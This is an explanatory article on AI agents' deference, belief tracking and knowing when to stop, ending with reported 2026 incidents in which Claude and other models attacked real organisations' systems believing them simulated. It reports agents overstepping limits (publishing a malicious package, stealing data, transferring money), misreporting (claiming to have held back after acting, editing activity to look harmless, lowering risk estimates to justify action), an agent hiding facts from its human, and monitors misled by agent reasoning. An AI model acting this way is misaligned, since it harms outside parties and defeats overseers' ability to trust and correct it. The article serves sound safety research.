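Some researchers conclude that deference should not depend on the agent's payoff calculation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of utilities to guarantee that an agent in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game is corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down and correct it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this framework as lexicographic. Higher-ranked utilities take strict priority, so no amount of task reward can make up for a loss in one of them.

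One reason to want this, according to Garber and colleagues, is that the payoff function may leave out things the human cares about, so the policy that maximises it may not be the one she wants. In the file game, the case for acting alone assumes that legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0. If the true figure were −20, perhaps because the code deletes a file that nobody listed, acting alone would earn −4 on average, while always asking would still earn 1. Compared with always asking, acting alone gains 0.75 if the payoffs are right and loses 5 if they are wrong in this way, so always asking is better if the probability of such an error exceeds about 13%.

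But if the payoffs are right, always asking loses 0.75 of a possible 1.75. People also have limited time to answer, and *The Oversight Game* deals with how to allocate that time.

Much of the loss comes from the lack of communication rather than from deference itself. If the agent can say which kind of code it has, always asking earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than acting alone earned without messages. In the amended example with two messages, a rule to always defer lowers the payoff by only 1/12. A designer who imposes such a rule should therefore give the agent a way to report what it knows.

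The rule must also cover what the human sees, because an agent can ask every time and still hide the information she needs to refuse. Suppose the agent has to ask but can blank out the version number on her screen. If it blanks it out whenever the code is legacy, she approves, because the average of all four payoffs is 0.5. The code then runs in the same cases as when the agent acted alone, and the payoff is again 1.75.

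The figures on both sides of this argument assume that the agent and the human share goals. If the agent always wants to run the code and needs no approval, the human's expected payoff is 0.5. If it has to ask, she gets 1 by ignoring its reports and relying on her own observation. The rule therefore raises her expected payoff by 0.5 with this agent, but lowers it by 0.75 with an agent that shares her goals and can't send messages. The game doesn't show how likely either kind of agent is, or whether training can make an agent with other goals obey the rule. Communication is also much less useful if the human can't trust the agent's reports.

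The examples with messages depend more on the assumption of rational play than the file game does, because both players must know what each message means. In the file game, a human who draws no inference from the request behaves the same way as one who does. The best pair of policies is also hard to compute in general, so real agents and people may not find it. If the human makes mistakes, deference protects her less and the agent has more reason to manage what she sees.

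A rule to ask "when in doubt" is also weak because it depends on the agent's own belief. An agent with a wrong observation model may be certain that a production database is a copy, and so not ask. A rule to ask before every deletion avoids this, but it takes more of the operator's time, and she still needs her own evidence to catch the mistake.

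## How well language-model agents track hidden facts and know when to stop

A rule to ask when in doubt works only if the agent recognizes when it is uncertain. The agents in earlier sections calculate their uncertainty, but a language-model agent usually doesn't. It may fail to discover the hidden fact (a problem of capability), be more confident than its evidence justifies (calibration), or see a warning and continue anyway (willingness to stop). Researchers published several controlled tests for these problems in 2026.

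### No written belief and no written observation model

A language model reads text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a program puts the task and the history of actions and observations into a prompt, extracts an action from the model's reply and carries it out. The program then adds the result to the prompt for the next step. The prompt is the agent's memory, and the program has to shorten it when it gets too long.

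In principle, the full text history is enough to work out the belief. But the agent doesn't store a probability for each hidden state, so the model has to infer the situation again from the text at every step. *Belief-State Engine* points out that two histories with the same belief can then lead to different actions, because the model also responds to order, wording and length. In the database example, the order of a "live" and a "quiet" reading should make no difference, but a language model may give more weight to whichever came last.

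Language-model agents also lack an explicit observation model. A language model has learned roughly how production servers behave from its training text, but nobody has written down the probability it assigns to one looking quiet. A designer therefore can't calculate how far off that probability can be before the agent breaks its limit, or use it to build a shield. As a result, researchers mostly test these agents' behavior in environments where the researchers know the hidden facts.

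### Completing tasks without knowing the environment

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task2Quiz, which has an agent complete tasks in a text game and then answer questions about the game's world. The 30 games have locked doors, containers, and up to 20 rooms and 32 objects. An algorithm picks tasks that together take the agent to every room and object it can reach. The 1,967 questions ask where an object is, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and whether something is locked or open. If the agent never took the action that would have revealed the answer, such as trying to open a box, the correct response is that the question cannot be answered.

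The table shows the results for agents that kept their whole history in the prompt.

| Model | Tasks completed | Questions correct | Location questions | Hidden-property questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% | 63% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 54% | 68% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% | 63% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% | 63% | 44% |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but answered the fewest questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B did the opposite. The scoring may explain part of this. An agent that explores little faces more questions whose correct answer is "cannot be answered", so it can score well by admitting that it doesn't know, even if it has learned little about the environment. GLM-4.6's results are clearer evidence that completing tasks and answering questions are different abilities. It completed every task in the easy games and far fewer in the hard ones, but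 its score on the questions stayed fairly stable.

All four models did worst on hidden properties, which an agent can learn only by trying something. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents explore too little because their training rewards finishing a task in few steps. Their scoring makes this hard to establish, because it already adjusts for what the agent had a chance to see. An agent that gives a wrong answer about a hidden property, such as a lock, either forgot or misread what it saw, which is a failure of capability, or claimed to know something it had never tested, which is a failure of calibration. The total scores don't separate these two kinds of error.

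They also tested three memory systems, which store selected or condensed information from past steps, on the three models other than GPT-5.1. The agent's task completion rate fell by 7 to 22 percentage points in all nine combinations, and in seven it also answered fewer questions correctly. They suggest that the summaries drop details the agent later needs.

### A puzzle with noise and changing rules

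*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in an unreliable environment. The agent must collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong, with a noise rate of up to 20%. Up to 10% of its moves fail. It can use energy to scan a wider area or reveal unknown cells. Some tiles have undisclosed effects. Touching one may produce a key if the agent has plenty of energy, or a hazard if it has little. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another place every 50, and after 100 its actions become less reliable or use more energy.

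The prompt warned the models that observations might be noisy and that the environment could change. Each model played 50 games on each grid size.

| Model | Games won, 6 × 6 | Games won, 8 × 8 | Games won, 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

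No model won more than half its games at any size. With 50 games, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points, so many of the differences between the top four models could be chance. Qwen3's failure is too large to be chance, but Qwen3 ran without the "thinking" stage in which a model reasons before it answers, and the prompt told every model to output only an action. The main results don't include a POMDP planner, so they don't show how many games a good player could have won.

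The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mainly moved. Early readings went out of date, so this approach made less sense here than it would if the facts were fixed. GPT-5 mini gathered the most information at the start. It took the fewest steps when it won, but on the two smaller grids it won less often than the other three.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and found that moderate noise sometimes helped. They ran only five games per setting, so one game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. The main experiment is better evidence, and it measures capability, since the models' goal was to win and they mostly couldn't.

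### Recognising when not to act

An agent can understand its situation and still go ahead when it should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has one task the agent should carry out and another that differs in one detail, where it should refuse or ask because, for example, an instruction is missing, a tool has failed or the evidence is contradictory. In one example, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document. The file's own data lists the year as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025.

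An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first task and stops in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%. If a task involves changing something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action. For every task, a language model judges whether the final reply amounts to a refusal or a question.

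| Model | Acts when it should | Stops when it should | Passes the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Skill at the tasks did not carry over to stopping. For a given model, the correlation between passing the two halves of a pair averaged −0.10, close to zero. The top two models have the same overall score, but Claude Opus 4.7 acts less often than the other, both when it should and when it shouldn't. An operator whose agent can delete data might well prefer Opus 4.7 for that reason, but the paired score gives equal weight to wrongly acting and wrongly stopping.

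Agents passed 28% of pairs in the hardest category, contradictory evidence, and 67% in the easiest, missing tools. The agent in the database example would face contradictory evidence if the server's name contained "test" but its traffic looked live.

Many of the failures happen after the agent has been warned. In the tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the warning from a tool in 74% of the failures. A model may read a warning without understanding what it implies, but GPT-5.4 repeated a label that said "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content, which looks more like a failure of willingness. The models were also no more careful when the task would change something (they stopped 58.5% of the time) than when it only asked for information (61.8%).

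Seven models pointed out that the instructions for rebooking a flight were contradictory only after they had cancelled it. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of such runs on tasks that change something. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

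The results are limited because each model attempted each task only once and language models generated the tasks, although three human reviewers rated 94% to 98% of a sample as well designed. In 17.8% of the runs where stopping was correct, the agent took no critical action but didn't say that it was stopping. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although it does less harm than acting.

It is also unclear whether newer models stop more reliably. Liu and colleagues report that the share of correct stops rose by 13 points across Claude models and by 22 across Gemini models, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at stopping. But they tested only two Gemini models, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and the three Claude models also differ in size, so these gains may come from size rather than age. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't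 cover Claude Opus 5, the later model in Antipov's report of a destroyed database.

A designer can also enforce stopping from outside the model. According to Liu and colleagues, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint before each tool call. It blocks the call if the instructions are incomplete, a fact needs verifying or the agent lacks authority. The agent then asks a question, runs a limited check or hands over to a person. The checkpoint works like a shield, but it has to recognise those gaps without a formal model of the environment.

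### Attaching an explicit belief to a language model

*Belief-State Engine* supplies the missing belief with a separate program. At each step:

1. The program takes the last action and the new observation and updates the belief by prediction and correction, using the dynamics and observation model that the designer has entered.
2. It writes the belief out as text, for example as a list of the hidden states with their probabilities.
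3. The language model receives this list and a fixed description of the task, and names an action.
4. A parser reads the action. If the reply is malformed, the program asks once more and then falls back on a default action, such as listening in the tiger problem.

The language model never receives the history. If it did, its output could again depend on wording and order, and the paper's proof that the agent acts on the belief alone would no longer apply. The program also flags any observation with probability zero under its model, since this means that model is wrong.

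The paper tested the method with GPT-4o, the lowest-scoring model in AgentAbstain. In the paper's version of the tiger problem, the agent starts with one reading, which is right 85% of the time. One comparison agent saw only the latest observation, and another kept an ordinary-language description of its belief. Each agent played 40 games.

| Agent | Right door | Listened, on average | Average discounted reward |
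|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 80% | 0 times | −12.00 |
| Belief in ordinary language | 80% | 0 times | −12.00 |
| Belief-State Engine | 95% | 1.45 times | 3.06 |

Both comparison agents opened a door immediately in every game. The second agent wrote about its belief, but this didn't make it more careful. GPT-4o apparently became more careful when it was given the number 0.85, which suggests that it could act sensibly on a probability but did not work one out for itself.

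The advantage is uncertain. In a separate batch of 25 games, the same set-up chose the right door only 84% of the time and had an average reward of −9.23. The paper states that its method is the only one whose 95% interval for reward excludes zero, but the interval it reports runs from −4.41 to 8.24. The language model also had little left to do. The paper suggests telling it to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward, which a line of code could calculate. An agent that followed this rule exactly would listen about 1.7 times on average and choose the right door 97% of the time.

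The second test simulated an attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, so there were 64 possible hidden states. The explicit belief brought no clear gain here. The average reward was −2.80 with the explicit belief, −5.40 for the agent that saw only the latest observation and 7.87 for the agent with a belief written in ordinary language, and the intervals overlapped widely. The abstract nevertheless claims better rewards in both environments. It also lists six comparison methods, ten ablations (tests that remove or change one part) and a replication on an open model, but according to the body of the paper, the budget covered only two of the comparison methods, three of the ablations and no replication.

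In both tests, the researchers who wrote the environment also supplied the observation model. They knew that listening was right 85% of the time because they had set that figure. On a real server, somebody would have to list the hidden states and estimate how often each one produces each observation. A designer could ask a language model for these estimates, but the belief would depend on the same unexamined expectations that the method was meant to replace.

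### Using stated uncertainty to decide when to ask

A simpler approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Other methods either compare many sampled answers, which is slow, or need the model's internal values or labelled training data, which users of a commercial model often lack. But a single stated confidence is ambiguous. A shopping agent may report low confidence because many shirts look alike, and then it should search more carefully. It may also do so because the customer never gave a size, and then it should ask.

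In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model numerically rate, at each step, its confidence that the action will help complete the task and its uncertainty about what the user wants. This uncertainty, u, ranges from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for a request that lacks critical details. If u reaches a threshold, the program replaces the chosen action with a request for clarification.

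The tests ran five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) in a simulated shop and a simulated household, where half of the requests lacked necessary details. The score, F1, combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. In the household tasks, the two-number method raised average F1 by 73% over a method with one confidence number, and by 36% over a version that also stored its earlier confidence. It had the best F1 for all five models in the shop and for four of them in the household.

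These are relative gains, so they don't show how reliable the questions were. An agent that asks every time would have an F1 of 0.67 when half of the requests are incomplete. The method also detects only doubt about the request itself. "Wipe this database" can be a clear request, so u can be near zero even when the agent doesn't know whether customers depend on the data. An agent that should ask about hidden facts needs a separate, well-calibrated signal for them.

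### Why confidence at each step says little about a whole run

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it is correct in 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated at every step and still give a misleading picture of the whole run.

For example, suppose an agent takes ten steps, reports 95% confidence at each and is right at 95% of them. The chance that a run contains no error depends on how the errors cluster:

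- If the errors are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
- If all ten steps fail together in 5% of the runs, it is 95%.
- If no run ever contains more than one error, it is 50%.

The step-by-step record of confidence and accuracy looks the same in all three cases, so it can't tell an operator which figure applies.

Errors often cluster because later steps rest on the same false belief. An agent that mistakes a production database for a copy may close the connections, delete the files and confirm the deletion without making another mistake. A reviewer who judges each step by whether it follows sensibly from the ones before it will mark nearly every step correct, even though the agent has deleted customers' data.

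Lin and colleagues measured calibration at several points along each run instead of only at the end. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were linked, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the points hid overconfidence late in the runs, when an agent may already have done something irreversible.

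An agent can't decide what to do from a forecast of failure alone, even a well-calibrated one. Lin and colleagues argue that it should estimate how much changing its behaviour now would improve the outcome. An agent that is 30% likely to fail may gain nothing from pausing if the cause is a tool that nobody can repair. An agent that is only 3% likely to destroy a production database may gain a great deal from asking one question before the wipe, and nothing from asking it afterwards.

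## Cases from 2026: agents that took real systems for a simulation

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests that were supposed to be closed simulations. Anthropic, which develops the models, has reported four such cases. In each, the model could not see directly whether a machine belonged to the exercise or to somebody outside it. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models started with false information about where their observations came from.

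All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts didn't list the systems the agent was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the released versions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the cases on 30 July. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth and published experiments on the other three.

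### What the models saw, concluded and did

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 failed actions, it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the live website of a real firm with almost the same name. It recognised that the site and its 433 users were real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In all four runs of this exercise, the model attacked the same firm and carried on after recognising that the system was real.

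Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it noted that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet" and that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and not acceptable. One step later it decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates and the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. After more than a thousand further actions, most of them attempts to register an account, it published the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it. The model took them for scripted actors in the exercise, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's live database.

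A 2026 date was not evidence of a simulation, because every real system in 2026 shows that year. It could seem suspicious only to a model that expected real systems to show an earlier date. Such a model underestimates the likelihood of seeing 2026 on a real system, so its error is not only in its prior probability of being in a simulation.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and tested at length whether it was real. The certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast for a real connection. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. More than 400 actions after these attacks began, the model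 recognised a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet, entered an outside party's system and read one person's personal information. It never described its surroundings as a simulation, but it treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps and considered that they might belong to somebody else in only 1%.

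Anthropic missed this case at first because its July search covered only about 141,000 transcripts. A later scan of 481 million found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

### Anthropic's July and September readings

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' dispositions). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

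By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as alignment issues, alongside the operational one. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning and recklessness. In it, Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

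The two readings are compatible. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The September reading concerns what the models did on those systems, which a false prompt may or may not excuse. An agent whose operator says it is offline should start out believing that everything it sees is very likely simulated. Security exercises imitate real systems on purpose, so realistic details should make the agent only slightly less confident. The September experiments test whether this reasoning is enough to excuse what the models did.

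### Did Mythos 5 weigh its evidence fairly?

Anthropic showed each tool output from Mythos 5's run to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It attributed the evidence to a simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%.

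This gap alone doesn't prove bias. The copies hadn't read the prompt, so they had no reason to expect a simulation, and Anthropic asked them directly whether the systems were real, a question the original model had to raise for itself. Even an ideal Bayesian would answer differently with and without the prompt. But over almost 1,900 actions, it would also grow more confident that the systems were real as many small signs added up, unless it thought a simulation would produce those signs just as often. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this when it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

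Other results are harder to defend, because the model's stated belief changed with factors that were not evidence. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package. The model also acknowledged harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

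In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% probability that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. It had received no new evidence, and it seems to have changed its estimate to fit what it was about to do. A risk limit can't constrain an agent that does this, because the agent can lower its estimate until the action falls within the limit.

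Anthropic then tested whether the belief affected the model's behavior. It re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, after editing the preceding output to make the system look more clearly real. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model now wrote that its target might be real. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, as before. A careful agent that had only been mistaken about whether the system was real should have become more cautious. The model stopped publishing the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

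In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The message appeared near the harmful actions, and Anthropic varied how many turns the model took between reading it and reaching the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

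The message was still just as valid three turns later, but the model gave it less weight after resuming its own work. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the descriptions contained signs that the environment was real. The descriptions can include false details, and Anthropic treats this finding as weak evidence.

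### The research model's lucky stop, and the question of permission

The research model had backed off after recognising that the company was real, which was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would do so within 100 actions in 43% of runs. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never back off in most runs. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

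This model's behavior did depend on what it believed. It backed off every time when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the system was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. It also read the evidence with bias, though less than Mythos 5 did. While it was testing the internet, it took 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas separate copies put the figure at 66%. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted the bias when questioned.

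Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was real, so further evidence made little difference. When Anthropic inserted a registration record showing that the firm had existed for years, the model still engaged the site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was limited to reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. The important unknown was whether anyone had authorised the attack, but the model raised that question in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

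All this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, at first for eight weeks. METR's report of 5 November 2026 covers a different subject, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and is separate from that investigation according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

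### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four separate model failures, because one outside company had built all four exercises. A case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests that the models are also part of the explanation.

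AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

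AISI does not list a false claim that the agents were offline among the causes. Some prompts did contain a different error, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The choice of model also mattered. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in 1 of its 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

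It remains unclear what the agents believed. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. The model also appears to have mistaken the software project for part of its task. NeuralTrust, a security company, relays another finding from the technical report: when a long-running agent summarises its own history to save space, the summary can turn a suspicion that somebody is real into a certainty that the person is simulated. In Anthropic's PyPI case, the model's acknowledgement of real-world harm fell to almost nothing after the first summary but rose to about 40% after the second.

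### How the belief that it is in a test changes an agent's conduct

Evaluation awareness means that an AI system detects that it is being evaluated. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, so the test makes it look safer than it is. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. In the system card it released with Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and noted that the model didn't always mention it.

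In the 2026 incidents, believing they were in a simulation seems to have made agents less careful, since an agent that thinks nothing around it is real may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone. To study this, Anthropic simulated the incidents, using tasks that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. It also built a second set of tasks, in ordinary software work, that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of the test environment.

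| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it believed that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs with Mythos 5, the model believed the whole environment was fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do harm after reaching that conclusion.

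In July, Anthropic thought more advanced models might respond more appropriately. The second column of figures mostly fits that idea, but the first doesn't, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The models that called their surroundings fake were also right, and may have noticed because the messages from simulated people read like a language model's writing. The results, like those of any simulated test, therefore can't show how often the same models would mistake a real system for a fake one.

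Training may encourage this mistake. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because the environment was simulated. It once paid for a ticket with a colleague's card on the grounds that it was in "a sandbox anyway". The environment was in fact simulated and nobody lost money, but an agent that learns to behave well only towards real people could harm them if it mistakes them for simulated ones.

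### Comparing the remedies

An accurate prompt corrects the agent's starting belief. In July, Anthropic thought its models might have acted differently if they had been told in the prompt that they had internet access, and the experiment with the explicit line about a live host supports this. But operators can only write what they know, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the exercises knew that the connection was open.

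An agent can follow a statement of scope without knowing whether a system is real. Anthropic suggested in July that clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. The later experiment with the operator's note supports this for Opus 4.7, but the evidence for Mythos 5 is much less encouraging. It did severe harm in 82% of the simulated runs although its task had a stated scope, and a reminder lost over half its effect within three turns. A limit in the first prompt might keep the momentum from building, but a designer who relies on one should probably have the software repeat it before each risky action.

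Verified isolation works regardless of what the agent believes or whether it is willing to obey. But somebody must check every path to the internet before the test begins, since the false prompts in these cases assumed an isolation that nobody had verified. Isolation also makes tests less realistic. AISI still wants its agents to have some network access, so it is building finer controls on which parts they can reach and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

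A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written down the harm it noticed.

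Giving the agent a way to stop is an easier measure. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without a penalty, the model ended the task in every run within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic made the offer after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, the model ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of runs. The early version of Opus 4.6 looked for a way to stop, but the one it had was broken.

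Training can encourage a model to stop when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic alters some tasks so that a legitimate obstacle makes them impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its development and continued training it with more of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

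A designer could go further and train agents to treat any doubtful system as real. One reason to do so is Anthropic's concern that models infer that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, when they may not be able to tell a simulation from reality. An agent with this rule would never wipe an unidentified database, and neither would an agent that plans for the worst case. The rule would not have helped with Opus 4.7, because that model knew its target was real and assumed it had permission. Agents would also need to learn that being able to reach a system doesn't authorise them to attack it. They could still take part in a security test, as long as the operator names the machines they may attack.
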